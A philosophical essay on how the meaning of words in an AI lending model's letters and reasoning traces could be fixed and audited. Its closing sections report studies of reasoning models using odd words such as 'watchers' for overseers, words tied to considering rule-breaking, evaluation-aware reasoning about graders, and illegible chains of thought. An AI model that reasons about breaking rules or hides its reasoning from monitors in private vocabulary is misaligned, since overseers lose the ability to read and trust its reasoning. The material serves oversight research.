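A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, so the internal state that triggers the flick has long helped frogs feed. Neander thinks the state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what selection shaped it to respond to. Millikan thinks it represents food, since food had to be there for the response to help the frog. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, the state is accurate on Neander's view and mistaken on Millikan's.

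The lender's model could easily have a state like the frog's. Suppose monthly swings in earnings activate it, and training preserved it because fluctuating incomes in the old files usually stopped soon afterwards. Neander's approach suggests that the state represents an income as fluctuating, while Millikan's suggests that it represents an income as likely to stop. These are the two meanings of "unstable" the auditor was trying to choose between. Either theory would make the content determinate, but she would need to know which theory was right.

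Coelho Mollo and Millière set this problem aside because they think traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable for a scientist who wants to explain why frogs snap at pellets, since both descriptions of the frog's state help to explain it. But the translator's letter is true about her income on one description and false on the other.

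In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content may be partly or fully "alien". A model could track features that matter for its reward without dividing up the world as people do. For example, the lender's model might have a state for incomes that swing in winter or come from a very small employer, if those incomes led to missed payments. That state would have determinate content, but no English word expresses it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's output gets its meaning from the internal states behind it, so the translator could misunderstand "unstable" in her letter even though she understood the English perfectly.

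### Commitments and challenges

Robert Brandom's account of meaning starts with what speakers do to one another, not their internal states. Someone who asserts that an applicant's income is unstable commits herself to whatever follows from that, including that the applicant will have some bad months. She also takes on a responsibility to show that she is *entitled* to the claim if challenged, perhaps by pointing to bank statements. She can no longer consistently claim that the applicant earns the same amount every month. For Brandom, the content of the sentence consists in these connections.

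The connections are mostly what Wilfrid Sellars called *material inferences*. The step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good because of what apples and fruit are, and needs no extra premise that all apples are fruit. On this account, a speaker is correct to call an income unstable when the norms for the word entitle her to do so. She makes an error if a challenge would show that she wasn't entitled to the claim, or that it conflicts with something else she is committed to. The error doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because Brandom distinguishes what people take a speaker to be committed to from what she is in fact committed to.

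*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) uses a similar idea to explain what language models lack. A program that labels pictures of tigers "There is a tiger" conforms to a norm for using the word. A person can also *participate* in the norm. If a friend replies that the animal is a leopard, the person can point out its stripes, take back the claim, or argue about which animals people ought to call tigers. Children learn to talk partly by being corrected this way, and adults continue to correct each other. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Sometimes a court has to decide how a word applies, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes.

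Schlangen wrote that the language systems of the time could only conform to norms. Today's chatbots can explain a word when somebody challenges it, and they can defend or withdraw what they wrote. It is harder to say whether that amounts to having commitments if the model keeps no record of the conversation.

Suppose the translator opens a chat with the lender's model and objects that her two clients have no plans to leave. The model replies that by "unstable" it meant that her earnings vary. The earlier messages in the chat are part of its input, so she can hold it to that meaning for the rest of the chat. If it later tells her that a steady job with an expiring contract would also count as unstable, she can point out the conflict. The next day, another applicant asks about the same word, and the model, with nothing from the day before in its input, tells him that it means "likely to stop".

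One could argue that the model has broken a commitment. On Brandom's account, other people keep track of what a speaker is committed to, so someone who forgets a promise is still bound by it. Here the translator can keep track, having saved a copy of the chat.

But the model differs from the forgetful man. Once reminded of his promise, he has a reason to keep it that he wouldn't have if the promise had been his neighbour's. The model can apologise for the conflict when shown yesterday's chat, but it could apologise just as fluently for a chat that another model had written. Nor will the apology affect its replies to the next applicant, unless somebody changes its instructions or retrains it. The model's replies do seem to carry commitments within a chat, since the applicant can challenge them there and the challenge makes a difference, but it is much less clear that those commitments belong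 to anything that lasts beyond the chat.

The translator's letter is in a worse position, because the model wrote it before any chat began, when nobody could challenge it. Schlangen's solution is to make organisations take responsibility for the commitments their systems appear to make, because a system can't "suffer the consequences". The lender can keep a record of how it has explained "unstable" to applicants and answer for any conflict. On the practice account, the word would then have a content in the lender's letters, but the commitments would be the lender's, not the model's.

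### Inferences without a practice

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's account suits language models better than its rivals do. Because it doesn't begin with intentions, we can ask what a model's words mean without first deciding whether the model has a mind. Models also seem to learn material inferences directly. A model picks up the step from "apple" to "fruit" from the way people write, without anyone programming in the rule that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa treat the human ratings used to train models as a source of norms.

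But people's writing contains bad inferences as well as good ones. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a version of this problem for theories like Brandom's. If people infer that a cow is dangerous from its being brown, their inference reflects their views on brown cows, not the meaning of "brown" or "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply that truths about meaning aren't clearly distinct from truths about the world, as W. V. Quine argued, and that a model learns both in the same way.

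The reply may be right about how models learn, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a stated reason is correct. People who write about loans often infer "unstable income" from "freelance". If that inference is part of what "unstable" means, the letter to the translator is correct simply because she is a freelancer, but if it's a prejudice about freelancers, the letter needs better support. Brandom can appeal to what speakers are *entitled* to infer, but how often people make an inference doesn't show whether they are entitled to it.

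Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept gets its meaning from its role among a thinker's other concepts. Their account does not rely on entitlements. For example, people think of a postage stamp as something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. They could recognise a stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, because it played that role. Reference to things in the world is an optional part of a concept's role and matters only for some words. So to find out what a model means, we should study how its internal states relate to each other, not only how it was built or trained.

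An auditor could investigate this by checking whether the model's state for "unstable" leads it to predict a bad month or the end of a job, which might distinguish the two meanings. But a description of the word's role includes the model's mistakes. If the model always infers "unstable" from "paid in a foreign currency", that inference is part of the role. To call it a mistake, Piantadosi and Hill would have to explain which inferences determine what "unstable" applies to and which don't. Brandom meant to draw this distinction with his notion of entitlement.

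### The best overall interpretation

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter trying to understand people whose language nobody has translated. She can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances. But whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, and at first she knows neither. If he says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit", or it could mean "hare" and he may have mistaken the rabbit for one.

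Davidson's interpreter starts from the *principle of charity*, assuming that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent by her own standards. Once she has roughly fixed their beliefs this way, she can work out what their sentences mean and then go back and find the mistakes. For Davidson, charity is more than a useful method, because content *is* what a good enough interpretation of this sort assigns, and a creature that came out wrong about nearly everything wouldn't have beliefs at all.

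David Lewis proposed a related principle, that an interpreter should assign people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their evidence and upbringing. This allows for reasonable mistakes. Suppose the lender's software converts foreign salaries at each month's exchange rate, so a salary that is steady in dollars appears to fluctuate in euros, and the model writes "unstable". Lewis's principle lets us say that the word means "fluctuating" and that the model is wrong about the salary for an understandable reason.

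If the file shows a steady salary, however, charity seems to favour the lender, because the meaning "fluctuating or paid in a foreign currency" would again make all the letters about foreign salaries true. An interpretationist should reply that the auditor has to interpret everything the model writes, not just the letters. If the model also writes that an unstable income is one that goes up and down, and that a steady salary in dollars doesn't, the strange meaning makes the letters true only by making those other sentences false or inconsistent. The model can still make errors on this account, because the best overall interpretation needn't make every sentence true.

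This answer works only if the model is one speaker. The same model may screen loans for the lender, write stories for somebody else and argue opposite sides of a question for a third customer. Including all this text gives the interpreter more evidence, but much of it may not express anything the model takes to be true. Using only the lender's files avoids that problem but leaves her with less evidence. The choice could affect the result if, for example, "fluctuating" and "likely to stop" fit the use of "unstable" in the loan files equally well, but the model's answers to other customers clearly favour "fluctuating".

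Sometimes two interpretations are equally good even given all the evidence. An interpretationist can't say that one of them is correct and we just don't know which, because on this view the correct interpretation is simply the best one. When the best interpretations tie, the content is whatever they have in common.

Many ties between interpretations are harmless. Davidson compared them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts. Suppose every income has exactly one file. We could take "her income" to refer to the file on the translator's income and "unstable" to apply to files that record fluctuating incomes. "Her income is unstable" would still be true in the same circumstances as on the ordinary reading.

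A tie between "fluctuating" and "likely to stop" is different, because the two readings give conflicting descriptions of the translator. Lewis's preference for natural meanings again doesn't break the tie. If the model's other sentences don't favour either reading, an interpretationist has to conclude that the letter has no determinate truth value.

### "Unstable" on each account

The difference in correctness conditions is clearest when we compare the translator, whose earnings vary but aren't about to stop, with a man whose steady, secure salary is paid in a foreign currency. We assume that raters approved of "unstable" only when earnings fluctuated.

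| Account | "Unstable" is correct for an income if | The translator | The foreign salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, from predicting text | people writing about such a file would call it unstable | Correct if they would | Correct if they would |
| Function, from ratings | it fluctuates | Correct | Wrong |
| Function, from predicting repayment | it goes with missed payments | Wrong if people like her keep paying | Correct if people like him miss payments |
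| Practice | the norms for the word entitle a speaker to use it | Correct if variation alone is enough | Wrong if only variation or a likely end is enough |
| Interpretation | the best overall interpretation makes it so | Indeterminate if "fluctuating" and "likely to stop" tie | Wrong on both of those readings |

The foreign salary example shows how much can depend on the training history. If people paid in dollars missed more payments in the old files, and training preserved the model's state for that reason, then on the functional account the state isn't malfunctioning when it responds to a dollar salary. On the practice account, the applicant can still ask what entitles the lender to call a steady, secure salary unstable, and the lender can't justify it with a statistic about other people's payments.

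An auditor who can't decide between the accounts can ask the lender to make them agree. The lender could define an unstable income as one that varies by more than a third from month to month, have raters reward the word "unstable" only when it fits that definition, and apply the definition whenever an applicant complains. Training would then select for the property the lender had committed itself to, and the model's uses of the word would give an interpreter good reason to choose that meaning. If the lender did none of this before it wrote to the translator, it can't settle what the letter meant by adopting the definition afterwards.

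## What a settled history of use is, and what fails without one

Lenders don't normally have to define their words, because past use has already given most words a meaning that everyone accepts. If a letter says that an account was overdrawn in May, an auditor can look at the May statement without choosing a theory of meaning first. She can do this because "overdrawn" has a *settled use-history*, which is a record of past use that meets four conditions:

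- There are past uses. Bank staff and customers have called accounts overdrawn for a long time.
- Those uses are regular enough to exclude rival meanings. People call an account overdrawn when the balance is below zero, and not when it is merely low.
- People corrected the mistakes among them. A clerk who called a low balance overdrawn would have heard about it from the customer.
- The present use is connected to the past ones. The model learned the word from text by people who used it this way.

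No record of use, however regular, can exclude every rival meaning, because any finite set of uses also fits some quus-like meaning. The auditor only has to exclude the rivals that would change her verdict on the claim she is assessing. So "unstable" can have a settled history for the claim about the fruit picker's income but not for the claim about the translator's.

### Which theories need which condition

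None of the theories of meaning discussed so far clearly requires all four conditions. Kripke's picture of names requires past use and a connection to that use, but hardly any regularity, because one naming and a chain of speakers are enough. The functional account requires a past in which selection preserved an internal state, but the state need not have been right very often, and selection takes the place of correction by other people. For Brandom and Schlangen, correction matters most.

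Other theories need no history. If meaning depends on a speaker's dispositions, or on how her concepts relate to one another, then her past is at most evidence of what she means now. The same goes for the version of interpretationism in Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), on which a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it gives a good explanation of what it does and would do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, by contrast, would say that even a perfect history of use gives a model's words no meaning unless the model has the right intentions.

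Most of these theories agree on what a word means when it has a settled history of use, so the auditor can give "overdrawn" its usual meaning without deciding which theory of meaning is right. If one of the conditions fails, the theories start to disagree.

A photocopy keeps the meaning of the original even if nobody meant to make it, but not every connection to meaningful text is enough. Suppose a program picks single words at random from a pile of books and happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word has the right history, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words in that order. A language model's sentences make sense because its training text did, rather than by this kind of luck, so a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

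### A speaker with no past

Donald Davidson imagined a speaker who meets none of the four conditions. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the change. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes Davidson's verdict that Swampman doesn't mean anything by its sounds, has no thoughts, and can't recognise Davidson's friends because it has never met them.

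Davidson's verdict is surprising, because he thought that content is what a good interpreter would assign, and an interpreter would find Swampman as easy to understand as Davidson. The functional account supports his verdict, because nothing selected Swampman's internal states for anything. A dispositional account implies the opposite, because Swampman would give all the same answers as Davidson. Many people are drawn to both views, so the example is weak evidence for either.

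If the lender copies the model's weights to another computer, the copy has those weights because the original did. Its words are therefore still connected to the training text, so the copy is not like Swampman. Wheeler's model that came together by accident would be like Swampman, but auditors will never encounter such a model.

But a word in a model's output can resemble an English word by accident. Suppose the lender's model starts shortening "total income, last three months" to "tilt" in its reasoning traces. This use has no connection to the history of the English word "tilt", and an auditor who assumed one from the spelling would misread the trace. She can't distinguish the two uses by spelling, so she needs earlier traces or training records.

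### How a meaning can change while everyone defers

According to *Proper name change* (1998), the philosopher Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" as a problem for Kripke. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo applied it to the island, thinking he was following local usage. If a name always kept its original reference, people who say "Madagascar" today would still be talking about part of the mainland, which they clearly aren't.

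Marco Polo's mistake alone may not have been enough to change the name's reference. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, long after his death. The reference plausibly shifted because a new settled history of use replaced the old one. Once sailors and mapmakers regularly used the name for the island, they would correct anyone who used it for somewhere else. Michaelson (2022) defends a version of the causal theory meant to allow for such shifts, so the example needn't refute the whole approach.

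The lender's model could repeat Marco Polo's mistake. Suppose its archive contains thousands of notes by clerks who thought "in arrears" meant owing money, when it means being behind on payments. The model learns from the notes and writes a letter telling a man who has never missed a payment that he is in arrears. The clerks and the model's developers may have wanted to use the phrase as everyone else does, but the letter is still false. The man and other borrowers would object to it, so the phrase still has its ordinary meaning. If borrowers also adopted the clerks' usage and started correcting people who used the old one, a letter like his would eventually be true.

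Philosophers discuss a similar change under the name *slow switching*. Suppose Oscar moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. According to PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching*, the usual view is that his word "water" still refers to H₂O just after the move but over time comes to refer to XYZ, the Twin Earth liquid. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson says that in such cases a person's concepts shift to match those of a new linguistic community without the person realizing it.

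Suppose an American lender sells its model to a British lender. To "table" an application means to put it aside in American English, but to put it forward for discussion in British English. Just after the sale, when staff put an application aside, the model writes to the applicant, "Your application was tabled," as it did in America. British applicants will misunderstand the letter, but the model's use of the word still follows American English.

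Oscar's years of drinking and discussing XYZ shape his later uses of "water". If the model's weights stay the same and it keeps no record of earlier files, it can process British applications for years without any of them affecting what it writes later. It is hard to see how the model itself could switch slowly then. A switch becomes more likely if the lender retrains the model on British correspondence.

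The auditor then needs to know at least when the retraining happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes the view that Oscar's new concept replaces his old one from the view that he keeps both. If retraining replaces the American sense of "tabled", the date of a letter may be enough to tell the auditor which sense it uses. If retraining adds the British sense and leaves the American one in place, she has to look at the rest of the letter. For some letters written midway through the change, there may be no fact that favours either sense.

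### Names that a model makes up

A model can also use a name nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier use.

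In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. Here even the thing named is new. They expected models to be able to do this, but assumed it for the sake of argument rather than testing it.

These examples are a problem for the view that a model is like a library, which only passes on meanings that people have already created. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which human intentions might still give the new name its reference:

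- Human raters might supply the reference during training. But models that have had no such training also seem to write meaningful text, and could probably invent names too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to be temperatures. But then the same model would write meaningful names if one team had built it as a chatbot and meaningless ones if another had built it to measure how probable sentences are.
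- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the prompt.
- Readers might give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but it has trouble explaining why the same words would be meaningless if the wind had written them in sand.

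They think a simpler explanation is that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how the model answers further questions about her. They think anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

An auditor may not need to go that far. "Marion Starlight" has no past uses, but the words that introduce it do, and they can largely define it. How precisely they do so depends on the description. Saint-Just and Couthon, two other members of the Committee of Public Safety, were executed along with Robespierre, so the facts about the committee and the execution fit them too. Robespierre may fit the whole text best, but only the other details distinguish him from them.

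The model also may not have chosen anyone when it first wrote the name. An auditor could rerun the conversation many times from that point and ask who Marion Starlight is. If the model always answers "Robespierre", that is good evidence that the name's reference was already settled. If it sometimes answers "Saint-Just", the name may have had no definite reference until the model wrote more about her. This evidence of what the model was disposed to say could substitute for a missing record of past use.

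### Whether later use can settle an earlier meaning

If a name can become definite as a text goes on, perhaps a word can become definite years after someone used it. The lender could then settle what "unstable" meant in the translator's letter after all. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) defends *temporal externalism*, the view that what people mean by a word now can depend on how they or their community use it later.

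Jackman's main example is an island where the only flying things are birds. Edwin, who lives there, calls them "aves", and nothing he has said or thought shows whether "ave" means "bird" or "flying thing". One day he sees a plane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen a plane on the ground, he would have said that it wasn't an ave, and would later have concluded that some flying things aren't aves. In either case, he would think he was using the word as he always had, and Jackman thinks we should agree with him.

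Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a kind of zebra in Kenya. They later named a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", then found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Of the two kinds, only the Kenyan one has striped feet. So Jackman thinks that if someone said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet, the statement was true, but it would have been false if the naturalists had explored the Zambezi first.

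Jackman denies that later use affects earlier meaning through backward causation. If someone said in 1995 that Clinton would be re-elected in 1996, the election made the statement true without causing anything in 1995. Later use is supposed to do something similar for the meaning of a statement. Jackman also argues that if past use can affect what a speaker means without her knowing about it, there is little reason to exclude future use. *Meaning in time* argues that Kripke's sceptical challenge supports a historical view of meaning, but rejects the idea that meanings also have futures.

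Jackman holds that later use can settle what a word meant earlier only if the earlier use left that meaning open. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, so its later restriction to girls was a change of meaning, and people who had called boys girls were not mistaken. Jackman accepts that the earlier meaning stays indeterminate if a community splits and its halves adopt incompatible meanings, or if the word falls out of use before the question comes up.

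An auditor can't rely on temporal externalism even if it is true, because she has to tell the translator something now and doesn't know how people will use "unstable" in ten years. The lender would also have an incentive to pick whichever meaning makes its old letters true. Jackman's first restriction wouldn't prevent this, because both "fluctuating" and "likely to stop" may be consistent with past use.

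A later paper, Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, gives her a better defence by limiting the view to changes that people make for epistemic reasons, not pragmatic ones. Edwin was trying to get the facts about aves right, which is an epistemic reason. A lender that picks a definition to avoid complaints has a pragmatic reason, since it isn't trying to get anything right about incomes. Training that changes a word's use because the new use gets more reward looks pragmatic too, unless the reward was for accuracy. The use of "unstable" could also easily disappear or split before it settles, since lenders retire models and different customers retrain them in different ways.

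The model's later behaviour can still be evidence. If the same version of the model refuses next week to apply the word "unstable" to a steady income that has an end date, that suggests it was already disposed to refuse when it wrote to the translator.

### What an auditor can assess when a meaning is unsettled

Newton's word "mass" shows that people can say a lot with a word whose meaning isn't fully determinate. Physicists now distinguish proper mass, which stays the same at every speed, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two are almost equal at everyday speeds, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that the Newtonians' word "partially" referred to both quantities and determinately referred to neither.

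As Jackman explains the view, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false otherwise. This rule gives the following results for Newtonian claims about mass.

| Claim | If "mass" means proper mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon | True | True | True |
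| A body loses half its mass on reaching half the speed of light | False, since it stays the same | False, since it grows by about 15% | False |
| A body's mass stays the same as it speeds up | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |

Jackman prefers temporal externalism to Field's account for words like "ave" because it lets people mean the same thing before and after a discovery. Field's account is safer for an auditor because she can apply it using only facts already available. It also lets her assess many reasons whose wording has no settled meaning. If the translator's postcode alone led to the verdict, "Declined because income is unstable" is false whether "unstable" means "fluctuating" or "likely to stop", so the auditor can report that the reason is false without choosing between them.

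The auditor can also stop the lender from switching between readings. Suppose the lender tells both the translator and a man whose steady salary is due to end that their income is unstable. If "unstable" means "fluctuating", the letter to the man is false, and if it means "likely to stop", the letter to the translator is false. The auditor can't tell which letter is wrong, but she can report that they aren't both right.

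The lender might reply that "unstable" means "fluctuating or likely to stop". If that reading also fits the meaning-fixing facts, it is another candidate and the auditor's conclusion no longer follows. But the lender would then have to accept that reading everywhere, including in files where the model called a steady salary stable although it was due to end. The auditor therefore has to include every candidate and apply each one to all the letters.

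### Four kinds of word

Before assessing a model's statement, the auditor can sort its important words by their history.

| Kind of word | What the auditor may assume | What someone must first show |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited and used as before | It has its ordinary meaning, and uses that don't fit are mistakes | That later training left its use alone, and which sense applies if it has several |
| Inherited but changed by training | It had its ordinary meaning before the change | Whether the new use is a mistake or a new meaning, and, if it is a new meaning, what it is |
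| New, with stable use | It has some regular connection to the files or to the model's other words | Which meanings the record excludes, and what would make a use mistaken |
| New, with unstable use | Nothing about its meaning | That a nearby definition settles it, or that all the candidates agree on the claim at issue |

The model probably still uses "overdrawn" as it did before the lender trained it. The auditor can check by comparing how the model uses the word before and after that training, including in unusual files.

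If training has changed an inherited word, how an auditor should interpret it depends largely on where it appears. The translator reads her letter as ordinary English and can object to it, so the ordinary meaning should stand unless the lender shows that it had told her otherwise. If nobody outside the lender reads the reasoning trace, applicants can't object to a new use of the word there. Training could then change how "unstable" is used in the trace but not in letters, and the auditor may have to classify the word differently in each.

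Suppose the model invents the word "lowtide" and uses it in thousands of traces about people who earn little in winter, but stops using it when someone evens out the monthly figures. The auditor can reasonably predict when the word will appear. But if the model then writes "lowtide" about someone whose earnings drop in summer, she can't yet tell whether it has made a mistake or the word always covered any seasonal drop. The record may contain no corrections of the word's use. On the functional account, she could look at what training rewarded. On the practice account, someone would have to start holding the model to a definition.

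If the model instead uses "lowtide" for winter earnings in one file, short contracts in the next and nothing recognisable in a third, she shouldn't pick the reading that makes most sense to her. The rest of a trace might define the word well enough for that trace, much as the description did for Marion Starlight. Otherwise, "Declined because of lowtide" is neither a true reason nor a false one, unless the only cause of the verdict was something the word couldn't possibly mean, such as a missing signature, in which case it is false.

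## Evidence from altered and newly added words

Words like "lowtide" turn up in real models. Reinforcement learning has left some models with strange vocabulary in their reasoning traces, and researchers have deliberately added new words to a model, which lets them see a word's whole history. Both kinds of evidence show that a word can affect what a model does, but inferring the word's meaning from that effect is much harder.

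### Strange words in o3's reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared in the models' reasoning far more often than in ordinary web text. On a set of hard science questions, "overshadow" appeared about 60,000 times as often as it does on the web.

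Some of the unusual words were used fairly consistently. "Watchers" often meant the people overseeing the model, and "fudge" and "cunning" tended to appear when the model was considering breaking a rule. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning from passage to passage and appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions".

A reader can sometimes work out what a word whose meaning shifts is being used to mean from the rest of the sentence. In one trace, the model wrote that something "overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions". The second half of the sentence shows that "overshadows" means "overrides" here. Another trace contains "They may test overshadow", with nothing nearby to explain it. An auditor could assess the first sentence but would have to guess what the second means.

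In one set of published traces, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". This lets us predict which words will usually come before "marinade", but we still have no idea what would have to be true for the word to apply to anything. These uses don't rule out rival meanings, so they can't settle what the word means.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how the use of such words changes during training. It compares versions of o3 from different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Each of the five test scenarios puts the model in a fictional situation, such as a job that requires recording safety readings. Early in training, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it wrote them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside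 the fiction, such as whoever might be monitoring or grading the model.

In one of the five scenarios, the model tries to get a high score in a repeated game. Suppose it writes, "Defecting would hurt us on the scoreboard." This is a reason about strategy if "scoreboard" means the score in the game, but a reason about pleasing the developers if it means the grade the model expects from them. The sentence is good English either way, so an auditor who assumes the ordinary meaning could be misled and might never notice the other one.

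The Decoder lists "watchers" among the stable words, while OpenAI lists it among the words that changed. These findings could both be correct, because a word's use can change during training and then be stable in the finished model, just as mapmakers' use of "Madagascar" changed and then settled. In that case, the auditor would need to know which version of the model wrote the trace.

### What "Redwood" refers to

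METR, another organisation that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation as the source of the test, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI replied that the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

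Suppose a trace contains "This test is from Redwood", and the test is METR's. METR reads "Redwood" as the name of Redwood Research, which would make the sentence false and the model wrong about a fact. OpenAI reads it as something like "people who test AI models", which would make the sentence true and the model a competent user of an unusual word. The auditor has the same problem with "unstable", but with "Redwood" two groups of experts have actually disagreed about the meaning.

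An auditor could look for traces where the two readings lead to different conclusions. If the model also mentions Redwood Research's staff or published work, it is probably using the name in the ordinary way. In one trace, the model wrote that a dataset "might come from Redwood RL research", which sounds like a claim about a particular organisation. If the model writes "Redwood" but reasons only about what testers in general want, the broader reading fits better.

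She also has a reason to be cautious about the broader reading. Unlike the sailors and mapmakers who changed what "Madagascar" refers to, the model has nobody to correct its use of "Redwood" in its traces, and everyone else still uses the name for the organisation. If meaning depends on shared practice, the model's habit looks more like a persistent error than a new meaning. An interpretationist could disagree, because the broader reading makes more of what the model writes true.

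### Scoring how readable a trace is

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose measured how readable the traces of 14 reasoning models were. The models answered questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. DeepSeek's R1 got a mean score of 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B got 3.78. Some of R1's traces contained gibberish, such as "Thereforexxx" and fragments of words from several languages.

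Jose also tested whether the illegible parts of QwQ's traces mattered. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, he cut the traces off where they started to become illegible and had the model answer from what was left. It got fewer questions right, which suggested that it had been using the illegible text.

But the R1 results depended on which company was running the model. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher reran the experiment in 2026 with Jose's own code but sent the requests to Novita instead. Each run used 100 questions without their usual multiple-choice answers, with three attempts at each.

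| Host | Mean illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.30 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

In the rerun, no trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o described their chemical notation as confusing or their explanations as repetitive. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a separate attempt to reproduce the R1 results, which also produced no garbled traces.

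About 70% of the most illegible traces in Jose's data led to incorrect answers. On the questions where those traces were concentrated, R1 was wrong 78% of the time through Targon and 48% through Novita. This difference suggests that something was wrong with Targon's copy. Both companies apparently ran the same compressed version of the model, so compression alone doesn't explain the gap.

Jose found this convincing and replied that faulty hosting had contaminated his results, so some of his paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. He thought the results for QwQ might depend less on the host, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning could be less useful to the model than readable reasoning but still better than none, a possibility that the rerun doesn't test.

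Jose's experiment with shortened QwQ traces doesn't settle that question either, because cutting a trace where it becomes illegible also removes any readable steps that came later and leaves the model with less text to work from. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a later test in which QwQ answered from complete traces. QwQ did better with the more illegible ones, but the advantage disappeared when the analysis controlled for length.

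The length of a model's stated reasoning can affect its accuracy even if the words mean nothing. A model runs its calculation again for each new token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. A hundred meaningless tokens could therefore give it a hundred extra rounds of calculation before it answers. If removing the tokens lowers its accuracy, they were useful to it, but this doesn't show that they meant anything.

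### Readable text with an unsettled meaning

Legibility scores are a poor guide to whether a trace has determinate content. The replication in *What counts as illegible reasoning?* found that different grading models gave different scores to the same traces. It also found that GPT-4o gave lower scores to traces that switched languages, even where the text was largely coherent, and to traces that showed confusion a reader could follow. If a trace about the translator's file contained the German phrase "schwankendes Einkommen", an auditor who knew no German couldn't read it, but she could use a dictionary to find out that it means "fluctuating income".

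The opposite mistake, accepting a readable sentence whose words have changed meaning, is more dangerous. "The watchers might check" would probably get an excellent score because it is short and grammatical and contains only common words. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to identify the changes in "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". "Disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to spot because they so often make no sense where they appear. A lender that screened its model's traces for gibberish would catch "marinade" but miss a change in the meaning of "unstable".

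### Private language, habit or noise

One explanation for the strange words in o3's traces, and the most worrying for an auditor, is that the model uses them with meanings no one else gives them. The sentences with "watchers" support this, because the word fits grammatically and appears in passages about whether someone will notice what the model does. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that the unusual words appeared at different rates in different test scenarios, as we'd expect if their use depended on the subject.

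Another explanation is that the words are left over from training. If a model happens to write "marinade" on its way to a correct answer, training that rewards the answer also makes the word a little more likely next time, even if the word didn't help. People can pick up superstitions in the same way: an athlete who plays brilliantly after eating eggs may go on eating them before every game.

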